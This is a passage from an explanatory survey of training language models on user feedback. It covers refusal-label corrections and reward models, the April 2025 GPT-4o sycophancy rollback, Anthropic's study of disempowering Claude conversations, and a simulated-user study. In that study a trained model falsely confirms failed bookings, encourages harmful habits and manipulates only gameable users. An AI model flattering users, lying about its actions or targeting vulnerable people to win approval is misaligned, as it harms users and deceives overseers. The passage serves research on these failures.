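When a model correctly refuses a harmful request, the user may complain, and the pipeline would then label the refusal as a bad answer. Peng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B look for such cases among the negative labels, and corrected about 572 of them. That is 0.3 per cent of the dataset, but it changed the reward model dramatically. They tested the 4-billion-parameter version on pairs in which one answer was a refusal:

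| Training data | Accuracy when refusing is right | Accuracy when answering is right |
|---|---|---|
| Complete dataset | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the refusal corrections | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the recovered positives | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the model trained without the corrections had learned to score harmful answers above refusals. But the model trained with the corrections wrongly scored a refusal above a helpful answer for 28 per cent of the harmless requests, up from 3 per cent without them, so a policy trained on this reward might refuse too often.

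The small number of corrections probably had a large effect because the dataset contains few refusals. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 1 per cent of WildChat answers. At 1 per cent, WildFB would contain 1,860 refusals, and the corrections would cover almost a third of them. Most of the others probably have negative labels, since users seldom reward a refusal, as with Meta's hearts. Peng and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs. The third row suggests they may vary a lot, since the recovered positives have no obvious connection with refusals.

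The check also covers only complaints, so WildReward's pipeline would label an answer as good when a user praises it for going along with an improper request. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, because users tend to praise a model that goes along with such requests. In logs from Chatbot Arena, some of this praise came from people who were trying to "jailbreak" a model (get around its safety training) and were encouraging it to continue.

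### Comparison with reward models trained on pairs

Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight reward models that had learned from preference pairs:

| Benchmark | WildReward, 8 billion parameters | Best of the eight |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |
| RM-Bench Easy | 83.5% | 92.2% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% |
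| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

WildReward scored lower than seven of the eight models on RewardBench. Its clearest advantage is on RM-Bench Hard, which tests whether a model can pick the correct answer when length and style favor the wrong one. The best model on RewardBench, which has 70 billion parameters, fell from 92.1 per cent on the easy version of RM-Bench to 54.0 per cent on the hard one, while WildReward fell only from 83.5 to 69.7 per cent.

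Peng and colleagues suggest this is because users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. That is plausible, since users can try out an answer before they react to it. But WildReward started from Qwen3, a newer model than most competing reward models started from. The team didn't train Qwen3 on preference pairs for comparison, so some of the advantage may come from the starting model.

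Reward models also did better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users. Jin and colleagues found the same for policies when they compared data from 1,268 users with data from 10.

To test WildReward as a training reward, the team had Llama 3.1 8B write eight answers to each of about 20,000 prompts. They paired the answers that WildReward scored highest and lowest for each prompt, and trained the model on these pairs with online DPO, so the answers came from the current version of the model. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, a reward model trained on preference pairs, chose the answers. The average reached only 58.6 when the model wrote all its answers before training began. The largest gains were on the two benchmarks that GPT-4o-mini judged. The team did not test whether users complained less about the new model.

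### Rewriting the answer to suit the complaint

A message such as "Could you label the y-axis?" shows how to improve the answer, and a score from 1 to 4 discards that information. Liu and colleagues tried to use it. They took 20,000 requests that had led to negative feedback and had GPT-4o-mini answer them again, either from scratch or after reading the feedback. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder ones:

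| Fine-tuning data from WildChat | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on answers written with the user's complaint in view gave the best results of the three methods on short questions but the worst on hard ones, where Vicuna scored lower than before training. On short questions with Chatbot Arena data, Vicuna improved, but Mistral did no better than with answers written from scratch. Training with KTO, using only whether feedback was positive or negative, helped Mistral but barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score.

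Liu and colleagues suggest that hard WildBench questions already contain clear instructions, while the training taught models to guess at unstated wishes. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of inflation and then asks for a shorter one. The training example pairs the original request with the short answer, so the model learns to give a short answer to everyone who asks about inflation. A reward model given only the original requests from Chatbot Arena preferred the rewritten answers to answers written from scratch 19 per cent of the time. When it was also given the complaints, it preferred the rewritten answers 48 per cent of the time, so they weren't clearly better even for the users who had complained.

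Jin and colleagues also use rewriting in their method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction*, but they add a description of the user. A language model summarises each user's earlier conversations in a "persona", which might note that the user likes statistics. The policy rewrites its answer in light of the user's follow-up, and DPO then trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original, given both the request and the persona. The policy can therefore learn to give short answers to a user who wants them without shortening its answers to everyone.

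For requests with no useful follow-up, the policy generates 64 answers, and a reward model picks the best and the worst for a user with that persona. Jin and colleagues used an existing reward model, Athene-RM, so the method still depends on a model trained on preference pairs.

They tested the models on held-out conversations from 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 model studied each user's history and judged whether she would prefer the new answer to ChatGPT's original:

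| Model | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 before training | 32.5% |
| Trained on rewrites made without the follow-up | 46.3% |
| Trained on rewrites guided by the follow-up | 52.0% |
| The same, with the persona in the prompt | 54.9% |

Training on rewrites that the policy made without the user's message produced 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained with guided rewrites, or about 70 per cent. The message added the other 5.7 points. Jin and colleagues also discarded low-quality examples, including any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. This filtering had a larger effect than the message, since the gain fell from 23.4 points to 2.5 without it. In a small study, although the ten participants were judging on behalf of strangers, they preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the untrained one 72.6 per cent of the time.

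Jin and colleagues didn't want to train Llama on ChatGPT's writing, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama regenerate the assistant's side. Unlike real feedback, the follow-ups in the training data were therefore reactions to ChatGPT's answers rather than Llama's.

### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the follow-up without writing a new answer. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each token in the answer it has already given. The credit for token i is

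A = ln π(token i | request, follow-up, earlier tokens) − ln π(token i | request, earlier tokens)

In the paper's example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that she wanted only YES or NO. If the probability of the comma after "YES" falls from 0.6 to 0.03 once the model has seen the objection, the comma's credit is ln(0.03/0.6), or −3.0. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.7 to 0.9, its credit is +0.25. Training then makes "YES" more likely and the comma less likely, as in ordinary policy-gradient training with the credit, A, as the reward. This is called *self-distillation* because the model learns to imitate what it would have done with the extra information.

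The method assigns credit to individual words in the answer, which a single label can't do. It also needs no classifier to remove neutral messages. When a user asks for an email and then asks what 27 × 4 is, the second question barely changes the probability of the email's words, so their credit is close to zero.

Training on real conversations brought modest gains. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained user feedback. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent, and its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow instructions, rose from 83.9 to 85.0. Randomly chosen conversations raised these scores less, to 50.7 and 84.5, and lowered the score on hard mathematics and coding prompts from 14.0 to 13.4. The logged answers came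 from older OpenAI models rather than the model being trained. Models adapted much faster when they trained on their own answers to simulated users (on-policy data). After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a smaller model beat its original version more than 85 per cent of the time.

Self-distillation doesn't solve the refusal problem. When a user objects to a refusal, training changes little if the model would still refuse after reading the objection, but if the objection would lead the model to comply, training makes the refusal less likely for later users too. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model toward unsafe behavior.

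It also learns from the whole message at once, although one message may contain several kinds of feedback. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) has the model split each message into parts first. A factual correction is a *fix*, because every good answer to the original request must get the fact right. A request for a kitchen analogy is an optional refinement, and a request for an unrelated poem gives no information about the earlier answer. One set of added weights learns the fixes as default behavior. Another takes the request and the draft answer as input and determines whether an optional refinement would suit them. If the model sorts the parts correctly, this addresses the likely cause of the poor WildBench results that Liu and colleagues reported.

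### Predicting satisfaction without a verdict

Many conversations end without a useful follow-up, so some researchers try to predict the user's reaction. In *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability a language model assigns to replies such as "That makes perfect sense!" after a given answer. The reward is the average log-probability of a set of positive replies minus the average for a set of negative ones. It improved Llama 3's win rate on AlpacaEval by 4.45 points, but the label comes from a language model's predictions of how people would respond.

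Other researchers collect ratings from some users and learn to predict them from evidence found in every conversation. In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) paid people to hold about 2,100 conversations with an assistant and rate each one from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied". They used these ratings as the ground truth for their predictor, TRACE. It converts each message into a vector that represents its meaning, rather than reading the words directly, and measures how far the conversation strays from the user's goal, how much the assistant repeats itself, and how long each side takes.

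Given two conversations with different ratings, TRACE identified the higher-rated one 68.2 per cent of the time. A language model that read the full transcripts was right 70.0 per cent of the time, and a combination of the two was right 80.2 per cent of the time. Combining them helped because they made different predictions on 38.7 per cent of pairs.

Each extra turn in a conversation went with a rating about 0.08 points lower on the five-point scale. Rewarding conversation length, as Chai did, could therefore make this kind of assistant worse. Longer turns by the assistant went with higher ratings, as Intercom's delayed replies went with more resolutions. Neither pattern proves a cause, and Gooding and Grefenstette didn't train a policy on TRACE. A policy trained that way might learn to reword its mistakes, since repetition was one of the strongest signs of dissatisfaction.

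Behavior can be even harder to interpret when the user writes nothing. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied the AI summaries that appear above search results in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*. If someone reads a summary and then spends a minute on one of the linked pages, the summary may have failed to answer her question, or it may have made her curious. Their system, STaRS, has a language model interpret each click, pause and new search in context before it predicts a satisfaction score from 1 to 5.

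The ground truth came from 6,589 ratings in a pop-up questionnaire on a commercial search engine and from a laboratory study with 31 people. On the commercial data, the predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with users' ratings and were off by 1.08 points on average. That was better than the other methods tested, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings. People who answer a pop-up may also differ from those who ignore it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) applies a similar idea to chat answers, with a model that gives far more weight to how people read an answer than to its length.

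Kongsilp trained small models every night on the attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of, to test what happens when models learn from users' opinions, which may be mistaken. In a shopping task, the users knew whether they had got what they wanted but were sometimes polite about failures. One version of the classifier used to label their reactions classified polite messages as approval, and three of the five models trained with it collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and four of five models trained with it stayed close for two weeks to the results of training on true outcomes.

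The same remedy didn't work on τ²-bench, where the customer can't see whether the agent has changed the database correctly. The classifier labelled the customers' reactions correctly, but in 80 per cent of the attempts it approved for training, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway.

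## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and the thumbs-up signal

In April 2025, users' approval misled OpenAI on a much larger scale than in any of these experiments. The company released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. The new version was very sycophantic. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when one user jokingly proposed a soggy cereal café, ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. The model also fueled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse.

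OpenAI published two explanations. The earlier one, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and blames too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) goes into more detail and gives these dates:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April, late at night | Changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
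| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | Published the longer explanation |

On Tuesday afternoon, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said that free users had the old version back and that paying users would hopefully get it later that day, Fortune reported.

### What the update changed

OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight on each reward helps determine how the model behaves. Engineers test many small changes to this training separately, then combine the promising ones in a single update.

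The April update combined several changes, including changes to user feedback, memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and how recent the data was. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI hasn't said what that signal measures.

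Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that the thumbs ratings seemed to be new to training, because OpenAI had collected them for years. Before the April update added these ratings, GPT-4o had already learned from another measure of what users like. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers side by side and asks which is better, and it did this millions of times a day. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on these choices, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reprints in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

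OpenAI says that each of the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite in the New York Times. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, they report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Training the same update without the thumbs reward and comparing the two models would test this directly, but neither of OpenAI's posts reports such a test.

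A small example with invented numbers shows how a second reward can change which answer wins. Suppose a user asks about giving up her job to open the cereal café. A candid answer explains the problems, and a flattering one praises her courage. The primary reward scores the candid answer at 1.0 and the flattering one at 0.6, while the thumbs reward scores them at 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the candid answer leads by

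0.4 × (1 − w) − 0.6 × w = 0.4 − w

The flattering answer therefore wins once w is above 0.4. The last column of the table uses the exact solution to the RLHF objective, with β at 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often:

| Weight on thumbs (w) | Candid answer's reward | Flattering answer's reward | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2% |
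| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 12% |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 88% |

Thumbs ratings make flattery more common even when their weight in the reward is well below the level at which the flattering answer has the higher reward. At a weight of 0.2, the model already flatters six times as often as it would without the ratings.

The example also suggests how several changes could each look harmless in separate tests. Suppose the thumbs reward alone would cut the candid answer's lead from 0.4 to 0.2, the memory change alone would cut it to 0.25, and a third change alone would cut it to 0.3. The candid answer would still win in each test. But if the effects add up, the three changes together would produce a lead of −0.05, and the flattering answer would win. Leaving out any one of the three would have prevented this, so no single change would be solely responsible.

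### Why the checks missed it

Before a release, OpenAI ran standard tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, safety tests, hands-on trials by experienced staff, and an A/B test with a small number of users. The April update generally did well on the standard tests, including those of the model's behavior. The safety tests that could block a release mostly dealt with malicious users. No test before release measured sycophancy, although it was against the Model Spec and OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

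The only warning came from the hands-on trials, where some testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in this testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and that it set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. OpenAI released the model because users in the A/B test liked it. Willison thinks the biggest mistake of the episode was that OpenAI trusted the numbers over the testers.

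The A/B test results deserved less weight than OpenAI gave them. Its A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they measure much the same approval that the model has been trained to get. Such a test can catch a policy that has learned to exploit errors in the reward model if real users dislike the result, because their ratings will fall. But if users rate flattery higher, the training reward and the A/B test share the same error.

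Suppose an update makes answers less useful, which lowers approval by 2 percentage points, and more flattering, which raises it by 5. The A/B test then shows a gain of 3 points. Testing the update on ten times as many users would estimate the same misleading gain more precisely. To detect the problem, OpenAI needed a measurement that flattery doesn't improve, such as whether the model mentions the main flaw when asked to assess a bad plan.

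Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were also more likely to return daily to the sycophantic version, so return visits didn't provide the independent check on thumbs-up ratings that they might have. The better a version does on both measures, the harder it is for a tester with only a vague feeling that something is wrong to argue against it.

Users complained soon after the release, even though those in the A/B test had liked the model. Flattery may please people in one answer and annoy them by the tenth, which would fit OpenAI's admission that it hadn't fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. The people who complain in public may also differ from those who press thumbs-up. OpenAI was monitoring user feedback over the weekend, so users did help to expose the problem, much as Cursor argues they do for a coding model, but the flattery they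 exposed was obvious enough to be funny. The late-March version that OpenAI restored as the default was also too sycophantic, according to Altman.

### Evidence that people reward agreement

Paid raters slightly favor answers that match a user's views, but a rater usually has nothing at stake. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper in the journal Science, studied advice about people's own behavior. They first tested how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, counting only answers that clearly approved or disapproved:

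| Material | Number of items | How often the models approved |
|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 48% more than human advisers |
| Reddit posts whose author other users had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% |
| Statements describing potentially harmful actions | 6,560 | 47% |

On average, the models approved 49 per cent more often than people did. For the general requests, the human approval rate was 39 per cent, and the 48 per cent appears to be a difference in percentage points, which would put the models at about 87 per cent. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, so sycophancy in this broader sense was not confined to OpenAI. It also predated the April update, since the GPT-4o version was from November 2024.

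Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then examined how such advice affects those who receive it. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict with another person and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half of them talked to a version of GPT-4o that took their side, and half to a version that disapproved of what they had done. Afterwards they answered questions on numerical scales:

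| Participants' rating | Agreeable version compared with disapproving version |
|---|---|
| I was in the right | +25% |
| I am willing to repair the relationship | −10% |
| The quality of the answers was high | +9% |
| I would use this model again for similar questions | +13% |

Participants also had more trust in the agreeable version's competence and morals. In the other two experiments, people read about a conflict and imagined being the person in the wrong. Telling them the advice came from a human rather than an AI made them trust it more, but didn't change how much it influenced them. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving advice, 75 per cent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received agreeable advice.

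In the live chats, the 9 per cent difference in rated quality was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. The margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If you picked one participant from each group at random, the one who had talked to the agreeable version would therefore give the higher rating about 59 per cent of the time. Training can turn even a mild preference like this into a strong bias in the model, as it can when raters slightly prefer confident wrong answers.

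The study's design probably exaggerates the preference for agreeable answers. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), describes two chatbots, one instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. People may prefer approval to condemnation and still value tactful criticism. The team had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral answers as approval. Also, no one knows who was at fault in the conflicts that participants recalled for the live chats, so the disapproving chatbot may sometimes have been wrong. The imagined conflicts don't have this problem, since other people had already judged them, and participants rated the agreeable answers higher there too.

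### How users rated harmful conversations with Claude

Anthropic has looked for the same tendency in real ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for those that could lead a user to believe something false, hand over a moral judgment, or let the AI make a personal decision that should reflect the user's own values. They call this *disempowerment potential* because a transcript rarely shows what the user did afterwards.

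The most common kind of severe case, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some of these, users suspected that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". Claude seldom invented facts and more often endorsed what the user already believed.

The team then classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it didn't arise just because people give better ratings when they talk about certain subjects, such as relationships.

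The ratings were different when the transcript showed signs that harm had actually happened. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Such conversations had a much lower share of thumbs-up than average. But when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, the share was still above average. A thumbs-down can therefore record harm that the user has noticed, but someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory thinks the conversation helped.

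This evidence is limited because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, people who rate conversations may not be typical, and the classifier made mistakes. Even so, if users generally noticed and disliked these conversations, the ratings should have been below average.

Rare harms also have little effect on an average approval rate. If an update doubled the share of harmful conversations from one to two in a thousand, and the approval rate for those conversations was 10 percentage points higher than for others, overall approval would rise by 0.01 percentage points. An ordinary A/B test would not detect such a small change, and if it did, the change would count as an improvement.

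A reward model doesn't have to inherit the full bias of thumbs ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and let the reward model choose the best. Opus then judged whether the answers were disempowering. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the reward model didn't favor them as strongly as the raw ratings would suggest, but it didn't discourage them either. Opus's judgments were noisy, and the team warns that the true effect may be smaller than the one it measured.

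### What OpenAI changed

In its earlier post, OpenAI promised to change how it uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also said it would adjust its training to steer models away from sycophancy and let more users try new versions before release. In the longer post, it added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and the A/B results looked good. This last change matters most for the failure in April, because OpenAI had been warned then but had no rule requiring it to act on the warning.

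According to the Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI also adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less agreeable. Many users disliked its colder tone, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

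In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The Journal reported that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on such signals. This training had increased the number of daily users, a rise that one person who had worked on GPT-4o called a "'wow' bump". Some employees had warned earlier that relying too much on these signals could make a model unsafe. OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing.

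User feedback is safer for choosing what to test than for scoring a model's answers. In May 2026, OpenAI said that its new GPT-5.5 Instant model made 37.3 per cent fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). OpenAI used the complaints to choose the conversations but scored the model on accuracy, so a model can't improve its score by pleasing people. This method misses errors that nobody flagged, including most of those that users were glad to hear.

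### Long-term satisfaction as a target

Asking people to rate advice later should help when bad advice has consequences they can see. The owner of a failed cereal café may wish ChatGPT had been less encouraging, and some users did later come to regret sending Claude's messages. Training on these later ratings would penalize some of the answers that a thumbs-up rewards.

How much measuring long-term satisfaction helps depends on how many people discover that they were given bad advice. Suppose that 80 per cent of users initially approve of flattering but bad advice, and 70 per cent approve of candid advice. If one in eight of those who approved of the flattering advice later discover the mistake and withdraw their approval, its approval rate also falls to 70 per cent. Long-term satisfaction therefore favors the candid advice only if more than one in eight discover the mistake. Some people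 may also come to appreciate criticism that they disliked at first, which would lower this threshold.

One in eight seems easy to reach for a business plan, but it may not be for a quarrel. If a chatbot persuades someone that she was right, she may lose the friend without ever apologizing and conclude that the friend was unreasonable. A year later, she might still say the advice was good. Cheng and colleagues didn't follow their participants for that long, but the advice changed the beliefs that people would use to judge it. Most users in Anthropic's study who had acted on a false belief still held it at the end of the conversation.

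GPT-4o shows that satisfaction with an agreeable model can last. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day, and some of them protested. One user had earlier told Altman that the strong bonds people formed with GPT-4o were "a measure of success". Many of these users may have been better off with the model, but they were the ones who had stayed, so their loyalty can't show how it affected everyone else. A company that measured satisfaction only among long-term users would likewise miss the model's effect on people who had left.

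Companies often use return visits as a substitute for long-term satisfaction, because they are much easier to collect than survey answers. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the practice by saying that people return to ChatGPT if it is useful enough. That is often true, but the rejected April update also did well on return visits. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may talk to chatbots more. In either case, a model trained on return visits would be rewarded most for its conversations with these users.

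A company could instead ask users what happened after the advice, such as whether the café is still open or whether the two friends are speaking again. Flattery has less influence on the answers because users don't have to judge the chatbot. But the answers take months to collect and depend on many things besides the advice. Someone also has to decide which outcomes are good, since closing a café or ending a friendship is sometimes the right choice.

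## Simulated users whose approval can be won by deceit

OpenAI withdrew its April update within days, so nobody saw what further training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have done. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of training with simulated users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that had already been through safety training, until its ratings stopped rising. By then it was lying to some users and encouraging dangerous habits in others.

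In each round, the model held thousands of conversations with simulated users, and a second language model rated the replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The team treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, because the simulator was bad at following an instruction to press a button only occasionally. They then trained the model on these labels with KTO and used the new model for the next round. The conversations started from about 128,000 situations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote.

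### Four settings

The team chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble. The ratings below come from simulated users who could all be won over by bad behavior:

| Setting | What the rater was told about the user | What the model learned to do | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants approval for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit | 4.30 | 8.61 |
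| Booking help | Doesn't like errors | Hide failed bookings | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice on risky actions | Rates by how she feels | Play down the risks | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Politics | Prefers answers that fit her ideology | Agree, however extreme the view | 6.76 | 9.62 |

In the advice setting, the user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as gambling for the first time. GPT-4o-mini estimates how likely she is to go ahead after reading the model's reply. If she takes the risk, she reports that she enjoyed it and tends to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model can therefore raise its ratings by making the risky choice more likely.

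Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds of training, harmful replies became common, and they then grew more extreme. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because their method can only reinforce replies the model already produces, and a safety-trained model rarely produces harmful ones. Small differences between acceptable replies were apparently enough to start the shift toward harmful ones.

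### A failed booking reported as a success

In one booking conversation, a user wants to take her partner to a rooftop restaurant for their anniversary. The assistant asks for the date and time, then sends a request to the reservation system. The system returns an error, as it always does in this setting. The error message, which the user can't see, includes an instruction not to give false information. After training, the assistant tells her it has booked a table for two on Friday 13 September at 7:30 and wishes her a wonderful evening.

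The simulated user knows what happened only from what the assistant tells her. A false confirmation pleases her more than an apology would, so it earns the higher rating. The reward then records a success because the assistant claimed one.

Stricter versions of the label wouldn't help. If she wrote "Ok thanks", Fin's rules would still count a confirmed resolution. Asking a thousand other users wouldn't help either, since the assistant would have told them all the same thing. Even checking the restaurant's database wouldn't distinguish the honest reply from the lie, because neither creates a booking. The company has to compare what the assistant said with the log.

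In a real product most bookings would succeed, but lying about the rest could still increase the model's reward. Suppose 5 per cent fail, and users approve of 20 per cent of honest error reports and 90 per cent of false confirmations. A model that lies about every failure would get an overall approval rate 3.5 percentage points higher than an honest model's (0.05 × 0.7), which would look like an improvement in an A/B test. Users would discover the lie when they arrived at the restaurant, after their approval had entered the training data. Honesty would earn the higher reward only if more than about 78 per cent of the deceived users who had approved later withdrew their approval.

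At other times, the model didn't claim to have made a booking but still avoided mentioning the error. It asked for more details, as if it hadn't tried yet, or suggested that the user might not want to go after all.

Some of this behavior carried over between settings. The model trained only to give advice on risky actions also lied about bookings, and its average booking rating rose from 2.91 before training to 7.68. But training on bookings left ratings for risky advice almost unchanged and slightly lowered those for therapy talk.

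### Targeting 2 per cent of users

Anyone can be fooled by a false booking confirmation, but many people who ask for help with a harmful habit want to stop. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that endorsed the habit, and the others to replies that discouraged it. The model also saw notes about each user, like those in ChatGPT's memory feature. The notes described gameable users as easily led or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

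Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. One test used two nearly identical users, both restaurant owners who described losing their tempers with their staff and wives. When the notes described the user as open to feedback, the model suggested exploring the causes of his anger. When the notes described him as believing the chatbot was infallible, the model blamed his staff and family and told him to assert himself more.

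Invented rewards show why a group this small is worth targeting. Suppose manipulation raises the reward by 0.5 with a gameable user and lowers it by 0.3 with anyone else. The average change is

manipulating everyone: 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.3 = −0.284
manipulating only gameable users: 0.02 × 0.5 = +0.01

A model that can tell users apart gets more reward by manipulating the 2 per cent whose approval can be won by deceit, and it loses no reward with the rest. If it couldn't tell them apart, training would discourage it from manipulating anyone.

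A gain of only 0.01 can still matter because the exact solution to the RLHF objective optimizes the replies to each prompt separately, and here the notes are part of the prompt. With β at 0.1, the solution multiplies the odds of manipulation by about 148 for a gameable user and divides them by about 20 for anyone else, regardless of the share of gameable users.

The measured ratings follow the same pattern. The last column works out the average for a population in which 2 per cent are gameable:

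| Model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users | Average for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained only on gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Trained with 2 per cent gameable | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

A company would never release the second model, because nearly everyone would hate it. The third has a higher average than the original and pleases both groups. Only about a ninth of its improvement comes from the gameable users, so the average does not show that the model treats them differently.

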